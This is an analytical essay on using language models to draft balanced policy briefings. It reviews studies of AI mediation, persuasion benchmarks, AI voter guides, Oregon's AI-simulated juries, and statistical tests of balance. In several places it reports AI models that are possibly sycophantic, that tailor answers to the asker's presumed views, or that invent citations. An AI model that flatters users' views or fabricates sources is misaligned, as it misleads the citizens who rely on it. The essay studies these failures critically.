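Each member of a group, usually of five, spends five minutes privately writing down an opinion and the reasons for it. The members never talk to one another. A language model uses their opinions to write a set of candidate group statements, perhaps 32. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates from what that member wrote. The system counts the predicted rankings like votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the statements that do best. The members then rank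 these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. A round takes about 15 minutes.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators received brief training and a generous bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This lead is modest, and professional mediators might have done better than these volunteers. The machine's statements were also longer (about 126 words against 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length.

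A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than those of the volunteer mediators. However, the panel saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's opening summary credits the machine with higher ratings for "perceived fairness". This may refer to another question, on which the panel thought the volunteers' statements were more likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. A council should care more about fair summaries and the inclusion of minority views, on which the machine did only as well as the volunteers.

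The critique round is the part most worth copying. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People may like a text more after working on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 50 groups to rule this out. Everyone wrote criticisms, but a version of the machine that never received them wrote some of the revised statements. The groups ranked these below the statements that used the criticisms. The city could run the same check on its briefing by having the model revise the draft once with the test readers' comments and once without them. If readers like both revisions equally, the comments probably didn't improve the draft.

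### How much weight each side gets

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the machine neglected minorities. They estimated how much the majority's and the minority's opinions had influenced each group statement by using text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a passage as a list of numbers so that software can calculate how close two passages are. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), an essay by some of the same researchers, reports that the first statements gave each side weight in proportion to its numbers, so a lone dissenter in a group of five would count for about a fifth. After the critiques, the statements gave minorities more than their proportional share.

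This probably happened because dissenters had more to object to in the first statement. Whether it is a fault depends on what the text is for. A statement presented as the whole group's view should perhaps give each opinion weight in proportion to its support. Proportional weight would be a mistake in the city's briefing, because if 70% of residents supported the charge, its opponents would get only 30% of the page. An organiser can still use embeddings to check whether a revision has moved a draft closer to one side's submissions.

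Support for the majority's position rose after deliberation, even though the text gave extra weight to minorities. A council therefore can't predict how a text will affect opinion from the share of it that each side gets.

Groups also became less divided, which did not happen when people read one another's opinions without a mediator. In a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population, separate groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial questions. This might be because the same arguments are persuasive everywhere, or because the same AI mediator was influencing them all. The researchers found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in participants' views. This is reassuring about slants that vary from one statement to another. But an argument missing from every statement would be hard to detect this way, because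 no group would have seen it to provide a comparison.

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg objected to the study in a letter to Science in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they are concerned that the machine's apparent objectivity affected how participants judged it. People may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its makers tuned the models.

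A small example shows why the choice of ranking method matters. Suppose the reward model predicts how far the five members of a group would agree with two statements, on a scale from 0 to 10. (The scores are invented.)

| Statement | Each of the four in the majority | The dissenter | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |

Statement A wins if the designers choose the highest average, and it also wins a ranked vote, because four of the five members prefer it. Statement B wins if they choose the highest minimum, the rule that best fits the standard of equal approval. The designers of an earlier version of the machine tried both kinds of rule. A participant who sees only statement A may take it for the group's common ground without realising that another defensible rule would have selected statement B.

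Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, so its apparent objectivity could have made them more willing to agree. This explains the critique experiment less convincingly, because the machine wrote both sets of revised statements and only the use of the criticisms differed. In the city, residents may approve of a draft partly because they assume a computer has no stake in the road charge. High approval would then be weaker evidence about the text than the council supposes.

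### Fair rules and reliable facts

In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues accept that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what they write, and they look for places where designers can build in fairness. The counting rule is the easiest, because an organiser can publish it or change it to strengthen the minority's voice. The predictions are harder to make fair. If the reward model predicts the preferences of articulate people more accurately than those of people who write in non-standard English, the final statement will suit the articulate people better, even if the count is fair. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes.

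The result also depends on the candidate statements, and the original machine had no way to make them varied beyond rejecting exact duplicates. If all 32 statements omit the care workers, the winning statement will omit them too. The same applies when a council asks a model for ten drafts and lets test readers pick the best one.

The essay also warns that a system built to win endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. Participants could game it, for instance by overstating their views to pull the statement towards them. Briefing reviewers face a similar temptation, but a council can at least ask them for evidence.

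The Habermas Machine was designed to combine opinions, not to check whether they were well informed. If four members of a group wrongly believe that most cleaners drive to work, the error can become part of their common ground. Tessler and colleagues propose adding an AI "expert on tap" that could answer questions, help people test their assumptions and perhaps counter misinformation. It could search the web or draw on balanced material that people had vetted beforehand.

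If the model used vetted material, the organiser would still need something very like a balanced briefing before the event. If it searched the web, it would choose its sources during the event, and no reviewer from either side would have seen its answers. An error in a printed briefing reaches everyone, but they can all dispute it, whereas an error in a private answer may reach one resident, who then repeats it to a small group. The essay does mention the danger of "cooking the books" by silencing minority views in the name of better information.

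Another criticism is that a mediator of this kind leaves out the human and relational elements of deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support deliberation in ways that enhance those elements. A system whose users never meet is open to this criticism, and the 2026 essay concedes that such systems may struggle to build trust and empathy. The criticism applies much less to an AI-drafted briefing, which residents would read before talking to one another in person.

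### DeliberationBench

A model that talks with people about a policy can change their opinions even if it wasn't told to persuade them. It is hard to judge whether that influence is good or bad, because people disagree about which way opinions should move. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using past deliberative polls as the standard. They take it as initial evidence that a model's influence is legitimate if conversations with the model move opinions in much the same way as a poll did.

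The experiment used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half came from the Meta forum and concerned chatbots, while others concerned taxes, benefits, voting, and climate and energy. Each of the 4,088 American participants gave their opinions on the proposals in one topic, talked with one of six models, and gave their opinions again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest formed a control group that talked about travel. In the policy conversations, the models' only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or maker.

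The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who discussed the proposals said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average person's answers shifted in either direction by 0.94 points on the general political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. Some of that movement is probably noise, since people seldom give exactly the same answers twice.

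Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations. This correlation was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot ones (p = 0.01). It did not appear in the control group, so merely using a chatbot or answering the questions twice can't easily explain it. It also held within each party and among people who began with different opinions.

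The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated them differently. For example, participants found GPT-5 less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others, but it moved their opinions about as much. This is another reason not to measure a text's influence by readers' impressions of it.

But the conversations did not bring people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points in the original polls, but it widened by 0.03 points after the conversations, a change indistinguishable from zero. The overall spread of opinions, measured by the standard deviation, had fallen by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 in the conversations, though this rise was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07).

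Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have been more sycophantic than human opponents. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) provides some indirect support for this explanation. In two experiments with 1,035 people, chatbots argued against participants' most polarised political views, and polarisation on those issues fell. So talking to a machine can bring opinions closer together, at least when the machine disagrees. A briefing always includes some disagreement, because it gives every reader a column of arguments for the other side.

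### Why matching a past poll is a disputable test

Each poll used in DeliberationBench had its own briefing, which helped produce the opinion shifts that now serve as the benchmark's standard. This is a problem for an organiser who wants to use the benchmark to choose a model for drafting, or to approve a draft because it shifts readers' opinions as a poll did. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts had to select the information in those briefings and that nobody can do this from a neutral viewpoint.

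One of the 65 proposals is the coal phase-out from the 2021 climate poll, for which the booklet printed three arguments in favour and two against. Suppose the booklet had omitted a strong third argument against it. Participants would then have moved further towards ending coal than they would have with a complete briefing. A model that omitted the same argument would match the poll well. A better model that included it would move people less and so match the poll less well.

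The organisers also publish their briefings, so models may have learned some of their arguments from these documents. If so, a match would be less impressive, and gaps in old briefings would be more likely to reappear in new ones.

A correlation can also be high when a model leans consistently one way. Suppose a poll raised support for three climate proposals by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 points, while conversations with a model raised it by 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5. The correlation would be perfect, even though the model moved people half a point further towards every proposal. To detect this, an organiser would have to compare the size of the shifts as well as their pattern.

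Past polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out questions on immigration and other subjects because the relevant information had changed within a few years. The city has no earlier poll on an €8 charge to compare with.

The benchmark can still be useful despite these problems. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, and recommend investigating large differences one at a time. If a model moves people away from a proposal that a poll made more popular, someone should find out which arguments it used. The model may be slanted, or it may have included an argument that the original briefing lacked.

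### Adding a missing perspective

The Habermas Machine works with the opinions that a group already has. A small Dutch experiment in 2026, reported by Xia, Wang and colleagues in *Consensus or Diversity?*, compared an AI that introduced opinions the group lacked with one that summarised the discussion, identified common ground and suggested compromises. The researchers were concerned about group polarisation, in which people who lean the same way move further in that direction after talking together.

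The researchers started with a national climate survey of more than 12,000 people. Software sorted the respondents into clusters with similar backgrounds, attitudes and arguments, and a language model wrote a profile of a typical person in each cluster. During a discussion, the AI compared the conversation with these profiles and picked the perspective most clearly absent. It then worked out what a person with that perspective would object to, looked for evidence in a library of documents the researchers collected from both sides, and presented the counterarguments to the group. It also showed a card describing that person.

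Sixteen master's students took part, in four groups of four. They discussed whether to make homeowners improve their buildings' energy performance and whether to expand offshore wind power in the North Sea. Every student tried both kinds of AI, one for each policy. In each 15-minute session, the online chat froze after every two and a half minutes of discussion for half a minute while the AI posted its message.

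With the summarising AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they initially leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members initially opposed the policy. With the AI that raised missing perspectives, most groups became more moderate. Fewer individuals moved towards their group's initial leaning, mainly because more of them did not change their views.

The students also rated this AI higher for balancing the arguments in the discussion (5.17 against 3.98) and reported learning more and understanding other opinions better. This AI made little difference to respect or empathy. The summarising AI was better at finding common ground.

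These results are too few to show that one approach works better. If a single group had changed direction, the overall pattern would be different, and the groups' average opinions already differed between the two conditions at the start. Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive, although they state them more firmly in the abstract. The students also came from one course, so they may have been more used to arguing about policy than most people.

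Still, the method could be useful for a briefing, which doesn't require interrupting anyone. The city could build profiles from residents' submissions and have a model compare each profile with the draft and list any missing objections. A person would check the list against the original submissions. Clustering is a weak point because a few care workers among thousands of respondents could be lost in a larger cluster of commuters, so the model should also read unusual submissions individually.

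The summarising AI's results also give some reason for caution. If most submissions favour the charge, a model that condenses them and looks for common ground may write the council a background section that also favours it.

### When readers know that AI wrote the text

An organiser who uses AI to draft a briefing should probably say so, and residents may read it differently as a result. In an experiment in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, participants mostly doubted that AI could contribute anything valuable to public debate, but they supported its use if people knew about it and how the system was developed. After participants learned that AI had written some of the debate answers they had just rated, over 90% kept the same opinions about using it.

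Some evidence suggests that an AI label makes people more open to arguments they disagree with. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments in which everyone read the same message opposing their own view, but the researchers varied its supposed author. In one experiment, on universal healthcare, participants who thought ChatGPT had written the message rated the author as less biased (4.21 against 5.06), more informative and less intent on persuading them than did those who thought an expert on the topic had written it.

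Other experiments in the series compared AI with a social media influencer on vaccination and with an advocacy group on gun control. In both, people said they were more receptive to the message when they thought it came from AI. In the gun control experiment, they also felt slightly warmer towards the other side (40.5 against 36.0 on a feeling thermometer).

The experiments compared AI with an influencer, an advocacy group and a single expert. Readers can easily suspect the first two of having an agenda, and even the expert may seem to be arguing a case. None of the experiments compared AI with a committee of supporters and opponents, which is the usual source of a briefing. An AI label might therefore help the motorists' arguments reach cyclists who would dismiss a leaflet from the motorists' association, but add nothing to a text that both sides had already reviewed. Tormala told Walsh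 (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that the research doesn't depend on whether the information is accurate. Readers might be just as open to a false figure if they thought it came from AI.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured whether messages changed people's opinions, rather than how receptive people were to them. They gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages on four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and some were not told who wrote it. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by an estimated 0.11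 points, with a 95% range from −1.73 to 1.96. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate participants rated the messages.

An AI label therefore doesn't seem to make readers more cautious, so the council can't rely on a label to protect them from a slanted draft. But the experiment took place in 2024, the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and they deliberately chose policies that few people felt strongly about. A local road charge may provoke stronger feelings. Older participants did react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one, which could matter in a mini-public that represents all ages.

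Plain informational texts, which resemble a briefing's background section, gave a similar result. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, trust averaged 5.21 among people who knew that AI had written the text and 5.38 among those who saw no source, a small difference that could be due to chance.

An AI label can also make a conversation less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, but it fell more among those who thought they were talking to a human. The studies differ in subject, format and the human source they used for comparison, so they don't support a general rule that an AI label helps or hurts.

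### Warnings that the model is biased

Accusing an AI of favouring the other side can make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans who held economic policy views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful.

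Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw a blank screen, and another quarter read a general notice that AI can be biased and that its makers try to correct this. The rest read a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing party's sources. For half of them, the warning also suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ties to that party and included a photograph of him with one of its politicians.

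Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%. Both reduced it significantly more than the general notice did. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken view, 34.4% of those given no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest one.

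People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more during the conversation. The model still had most of its effect, but afterwards they trusted AI less and were less willing to have such a conversation again.

In these conversations the model openly tried to change people's minds, so a warning may have less effect on a two-sided briefing. It could also have more effect, because residents can't question a printed briefing. The experiment suggests that the council should disclose its use of AI in plain, general terms before anyone else does so in a hostile way. Opponents of the charge may start to doubt even the sound traffic figures if a campaign group tells them that the council's AI favours cyclists.

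In PARETO, raters did not know which model had written a text, which is the right way to compare texts. Residents, however, will know where the briefing came from, so the council should test how that affects their approval. It could tell a random third of its test readers nothing about the author, give another third the disclosure it plans to print, and show the last third a warning of the kind a campaign group might issue. If 65% of opponents approve of the draft in the first two groups but only 50% do after the warning, rewriting the draft is unlikely to recover the 15 points, since all three groups read the same words. Naming the opponents who reviewed the draft might help more, and the council could test that with a fourth group.

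## AI-written information already given to citizens

Before the election of 19 May 2026, voters in Lane County, Oregon, could read three AI-written summaries in their official voters' pamphlet. The summaries gave arguments on both sides to people about to vote, though they weren't briefings for a mini-public. Organisers elsewhere have tried language models inside a citizens' assembly and as guides that answer voters' questions.

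### The simulated juries in Oregon

Clay Shentrup, a software engineer in Portland, wanted to promote the Citizens' Initiative Review, Oregon's system of statements written by voters. He couldn't afford to bring two dozen people together for a week. According to Lookout Eugene-Springfield, a local news outlet, he instead asked Claude to assemble a "jury" matching the population's demographics. He gave it all the information he could find about each measure, plus background on how the reviews work, and Claude simulated the jurors' assessment and votes.

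Shentrup chose one city, one county and one state measure. The city measure would let the heads of Eugene's departments live outside the city. A former city manager thought the residency rule made recruiting harder, according to KLCC's *Eugene Charter amendments on the May ballot* (2026). The county's Watersheds Bill of Rights would give local ecosystems a right to exist and flourish free from pollution, and let the public sue governments or companies for violations. On the state measure, a "yes" vote would uphold increases in the gas tax and other transport charges, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Increase to Gas Tax, Payroll Tax, and Vehicle Registration Fees Referendum*, so the simulated jury's 12–11 vote for repeal was a vote against the measure.

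| Measure | Simulated jurors in favour | Simulated jurors against |
|---|---|---|
| Let Eugene's department heads live outside the city | 16 | 7 |
| Lane County Watersheds Bill of Rights | 10 | 13 |
| Measure 120, on the gas tax and other transport charges | 11 | 12 |

One model produced the votes of all 23 imaginary jurors. A second run with the same instructions might have given different numbers, and a single changed vote on the gas tax would have reversed the verdict. Neither Lookout Eugene-Springfield nor the pamphlet mentions any repeat runs. Polls pointed to a heavy defeat for the taxes, but Shentrup wrote that the near-tie showed the choice was harder than either side admitted. It may only show that Claude tends to divide imaginary juries fairly evenly.

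The watershed text appears in full in the Oregon Secretary of State's *Measure 20-373*, among the arguments in opposition. Its headline is "A Citizens' Jury Voted 13–10 Against This Measure". The first paragraph discloses that AI simulated the review, but the next describes a panel that "deliberated for five days". The majority's reasons take up 56 words and the minority's 23. The text includes among the majority's reasons that legal experts agree the law "will be struck down", but it doesn't name any. It ends with what both sides agreed on, that the county's water deserves protection, followed by the sentence "This measure is not the right vehicle", although ten of the simulated jurors had voted for the measure.

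The gas-tax text in the Oregon Secretary of State's *Measure 120* is less lopsided, with about 70 words for the majority's reasons and 40 for the minority's. But its disclosure is worse, because it calls the panel "simulated" without mentioning AI and then refers to five days of testimony from legislators, economists, tribal leaders and others. A voter could easily think that real tribal leaders had testified. One of the minority's arguments is that tribal communities would lose access to medical care, and readers might give it more or less weight if they knew a model had written it.

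Nobody seems to have checked whether the summaries were balanced. Lookout Eugene-Springfield mentions no review by supporters or opponents of the measures, and the state doesn't require one. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Voters' Pamphlet* (2026) rules let anyone file an argument by paying $1,200 or collecting 500 voters' signatures. The state prints arguments as submitted, without checking facts or correcting errors. This is reasonable for campaign statements, because officials who edited them would be accused of favouritism, and readers know that campaigners wrote them. It works less well for a text that looks like the findings of a neutral panel. Even in a brief review, a committed supporter of the watershed measure would probably have objected to the last sentence of the draft.

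The pamphlet's format may also have contributed to the imbalance. It has separate sections for arguments in favour and against, and no place for a text that gives both. Shentrup's argument was still unusual among those against the watershed measure in explaining why anyone might vote for it. It also linked to the full simulation, which a sceptical voter could inspect.

KLCC's *Voters reject Lane County Watersheds Bill of Rights initiative* (2026) reports that the watershed measure was losing by 64% to 36% in the first returns. This doesn't show whether the AI text changed any votes, since the pamphlet printed more than a dozen other arguments against the measure. *A proposal for Portland*, a page on Shentrup's website, reports that statements by real juries produced a 6–10% shift towards the jury's position in controlled studies. No one seems to have tested whether simulated verdicts have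 a similar effect, but if they do, one run of a model could matter in a close election.

### AI inside a Finnish assembly

In the Finnish case, the model was used to help citizens write their own text. Some mini-publics finish with a written statement of the main facts and arguments, which can be slow for a large group to produce. *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a pilot at the Citizens' Assembly on Energy Consumption in Finland in winter 2025. Researchers from the University of Turku tested several ways of using generative AI to support the statement. The intended tasks included formulating questions for experts, and summarising, prioritising and editing arguments.

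They evaluated the tools by surveying participants and facilitators and observing different stages of the process. Their abstract gives the aims, to identify benefits and pitfalls and to work out how people and AI should divide the work, but no results. The assembly's website, Kansalaiskokous' *Publications*, lists a Finnish-language report on the organisers' experiences with AI, dated May 2025. The abstract is therefore evidence that an assembly has tried these uses, but not that they worked.

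The tasks differ in how easily participants can catch a mistake. If the model rewords someone's question, that person can read the new version and say that it isn't what they meant. Prioritising is riskier because an argument that the model ranks too low may disappear from the statement, though the person who made it is in the room and may ask why it was left out. The city's briefing has no such protection, because the model drafts it before the residents meet, and there may be no care worker among them to notice a missing argument.

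Surveys of participants could easily miss this kind of loss. An organiser who uses a model this way should keep the list of arguments from before the edit and have someone compare it with the final text.

### Which of the early faults remain

In the early trial mentioned at the start, ChatGPT gave Mowbray useful overviews, but it also cited sources that did not exist, provided no personal testimony and followed the slant of the prompt. That model is now long out of date, so each fault needs to be checked again with newer models.

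The British government published its Net Zero Strategy in October 2021, but Mowbray says the strategy doesn't exist and gives it as her example of a source ChatGPT invented when it recommended reading to her. A vague reference to a real document can look like an invention, so anyone checking a briefing should search for the subject as well as the exact title.

Her general finding has held up better than her example. In June 2026, Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed a petition because it contained false AI-generated citations, and struck out a response in a separate case for similar reasons (Buckley, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*). The court had not dealt with the problem before. If such citations can get into a filing to a state's highest court, they can also get into a briefing that a busy official approves.

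AI models' agreement with the prompt has changed more. Mowbray asked ChatGPT for a conspiratorial story about 15-minute cities, a planning idea in which people live close to the shops and services they need. ChatGPT wrote an original and plausible one, though its safeguards made outright misinformation harder to obtain. However, writing a story on request isn't quite the same as agreeing with it.

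Current models seldom accept a plainly false claim. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots on questions about elections in ten American states. Some were leading questions containing a false or misleading claim, for instance about voting machines. No chatbot affirmed such claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers to 22% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18%. Another model graded the answers, and people checked 5% of its grades.

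These claims could be checked against official records. A request for a briefing on "the council's war on drivers" contains an opinion, which cannot be refuted with records, and the audits described earlier found that models still adapt their answers to the presumed views of the person asking. The fault has therefore declined most in answers to requests whose claims are easiest to check.

The same test included 15 ordinary questions per state about topics such as registration and voting by post. In English, 29% of the answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong. More than half of these were accurate but omitted something a voter needed, such as a deadline. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete. Muse Spark scored 61% and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. When the researchers asked the questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers across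 all six chatbots fell from 71% to 55%.

The failure rates may be higher than in everyday use, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly for their recent rule changes and disputes. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between chatbots mean little. But a road charge has similar rules, including exemptions, payment deadlines and penalties, and a model could easily describe last year's version of the scheme. The Spanish results are a good reason to check a translated briefing against the facts as well as the English text.

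The researchers' method is also worth copying. Before grading answers to the ordinary questions, they used official sources to list everything a complete answer had to contain. An official who writes such a list for the charge before opening the draft is more likely to notice that the exemption for disabled drivers is missing.

A better model alone can't fix the lack of personal testimony. Mowbray worried that facts without personal experience might make it harder for participants to engage with one another. A current model will readily write a moving account by a care worker who pays €8 to visit her patients, but the account will be invented. Oregon's imaginary jurors raise the same problem. The city would do better to print a few sentences from a real care worker, with her permission, and a few from someone who expects to gain from faster buses.

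Case reports like those from Oregon, and Mowbray's trial, show which failures can occur, and one clear case is enough to put a failure on a reviewer's checklist. They can't show how often a failure occurs, because fair briefings and petitions with sound citations don't make the news. They also can't show whether a text swayed anyone's opinion, because they have no comparison group of similar people who read something else. Two experiments with AI voter guides did have comparison groups.

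### AI voter guides

A Stanford team built an AI voter guide for the 2024 American elections, using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* summarises an experiment that tested the guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used the guide, and the others used whatever source of election information they preferred. Those with the guide reported a greater intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences.

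The team judged bias by asking users, who rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Users may not have noticed what it left out, and the summary doesn't give separate figures for each party's supporters.

The closer match between preferences and candidates is somewhat better evidence. A guide that steered everyone towards one party would have worsened the match for many of the other party's supporters. But a guide that changed people's policy preferences along with their choice of candidate could leave the match intact, and an average might hide a worse match among one party's supporters. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the Ballotpedia data, because the control group may have read something different. The team plans to study another assistant, VoteMate, including an audit of its accuracy and neutrality against leading models.

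For their paper *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters in October 2024 and assigned each to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half of them had the official state voter guide in digital form. The rest had BallotBot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini and drew its answers from that guide, so both groups were given the same information. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a document and adds them to the model's prompt.

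Everyone then answered five factual questions with their source open. The two groups did equally well on questions answered near the start of the guide. On questions that required reading further, BallotBot cut the share of wrong answers from 24.3% to 10.6%, and its users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. They also spent 80% longer looking into a question of their own choosing, but were no more likely to say they had found the answer. A week later, without either source, the groups scored the same.

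The experiment's main outcomes were knowledge, the effort of finding information, engagement and reported voting, not balance. Its closest test of bias was whether BallotBot's users voted "yes" more often. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect, but they call the result imprecise. Only 913 people completed the final survey. If they were split into two equal groups and opinion was evenly divided, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups would be about ±6.5 percentage points, or about ±11 for any single ballot measure.

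An average across the three measures could also hide a political lean. A chatbot that favoured the left would tend to raise support for a higher minimum wage and rent control and lower support for tougher penalties, so the effects on "yes" votes would partly cancel out. An organiser who repeats the experiment should decide in advance which answer on each measure counts as left-leaning and which as right-leaning, then combine the results on that basis.

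A chatbot is also harder to review than a printed briefing. BallotBot's users sent it about nine messages each, and its replies averaged 96 words, so the typical user read about 860 words that nobody else saw in quite the same form. Reviewers from both sides can't approve roughly 700 different texts in advance. They could only test the chatbot with likely questions beforehand and read a sample of the conversations afterwards.

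Both guides drew on material that people had already prepared. California's guide contains an impartial analysis of each measure, arguments submitted by supporters and opponents, and each side's rebuttal, so BallotBot didn't have to generate or select the arguments. The experiments are fairly good evidence that a model can help people use a two-sided text, but weak evidence that it can write one. The city could offer residents a similar chatbot that answers from the finished briefing. But if the briefing omits the care workers, the chatbot will probably omit them too when a resident asks who would pay the charge most often.

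## Deciding whether a briefing passes

BallotBot had no clear effect on how Californians voted, but the experiment was too small to rule out a shift of several percentage points. An organiser could easily mistake a result like that for proof of balance. Before printing the draft, the city council needs to know how large an imbalance its own tests could have missed.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

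A conventional significance test measures how surprising the results would be if there were no imbalance. With few participants, even a large imbalance may not produce a significant result. When 50 readers on each side rated the city's draft earlier, the strength gap was −0.25, with a 95% range from −0.84 to +0.34. The range includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant, but the range also includes −0.8, which would be a marked tilt against the charge.

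A council that wants to publish can therefore get "no significant difference" for almost any draft by asking very few people. Suppose a second council asks 200 readers on each side and finds the same gap of −0.25, with a slightly smaller standard deviation than before, 2.5 points, among readers on the same side. The standard error, which is roughly how far chance is likely to push the estimate from the true value, is then 2.5/√400, or 0.125. The 95% range runs from −0.495 to −0.005, which just excludes zero. The second council therefore has to report a significant imbalance in the same draft for which the first, with much less evidence, reports none.

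### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the briefing is unbalanced by at least some margin, fixed in advance, and the briefing passes only if the ratings are strong enough to reject that assumption. With a margin of 0.5, the ratings must rule out both a gap of −0.5 or lower and a gap of +0.5 or higher. The council measures how many standard errors separate its estimate from each limit:

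(−0.25 + 0.5) / 0.125 = 2.0 and (0.5 + 0.25) / 0.125 = 6.0

Both results must exceed 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. They do, so the draft passes. With a margin of 0.3, the results are 0.4 and 4.4, and the draft doesn't pass because 0.4 is well below the cut-off.

A 90% confidence interval is a faster way to get the same answer. Here it is −0.25 ± 1.645 × 0.125, or about −0.46 to −0.04. The draft passes if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test allows a 5% risk of error at each limit. The true gap can't be beyond both limits at once, so a briefing whose true gap is as large as the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing.

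| Readers | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Passes a margin of 0.3? | Passes a margin of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (standard deviation 3) | −0.74 to +0.24 | No | No | No |
| 400 (standard deviation 2.5) | −0.46 to −0.04 | Yes | No | Yes |

Failing the 0.3 margin doesn't prove that the draft is too lopsided. The whole interval would have to lie below −0.3 to show that, and this one extends above it. The council could recruit more readers, but if the true gap is −0.25, it would need about 15,500 for an 80% chance of passing. It would do better to check whether the model wrote one of the columns badly.

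The council should work out the number of readers before it starts. If the true gap is zero, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (standard deviation / margin)².

The value 1.282 corresponds to a 10% risk of failing at each limit, or 20% in total. With a standard deviation of 2.5 and a margin of 0.3, the test needs about 595 readers, half from each side. A margin of 0.5 needs only about 215, and a margin of 0.15 needs about 2,380. If 70% of the readers support the charge and the council weights the two sides equally, the number needed at the 0.3 margin rises from 595 to about 710.

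Assuming a true gap of zero is also optimistic. If the gap is really −0.1, which hardly anyone would mind, a draft tested on 595 readers has only about a 61% chance of passing the 0.3 margin. A council that can afford only the minimum sample should expect some good briefings to fail.

The same test works for approval. If 65% of each side approves and there are 200 readers a side, the 90% interval for the difference is about ±8 percentage points. A margin of 10 points is then barely workable, and no draft could pass with a margin of 5 points.

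### Where the margin comes from

The same ratings pass with a margin of 0.5 and fail with a margin of 0.3, so the choice of margin can decide the result. The simplest choice is a fixed margin, which the council can announce in advance and use for forty briefings so that their results can be compared. However, nothing about road charging makes 0.5 the right margin. It equals a fifth of the standard deviation here, which researchers conventionally call a small effect, but a small effect may still matter if the residents are evenly divided.

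A human-written text on the same question gives some basis for the number. In the earlier invented example, the best human-written cases had a gap of −1.20. It makes more sense to test the difference between the draft's gap and this one than to accept any gap up to 1.20. Otherwise, a draft that tilted 1.1 points towards the charge would pass, even though it differed from the human texts by 2.3 points. For the city's draft, the difference is −0.25 − (−1.20), or 0.95 in favour of the charge. If the standard error is again 0.125, the 90% interval runs from 0.74 to 1.16, all of it above 0.5.

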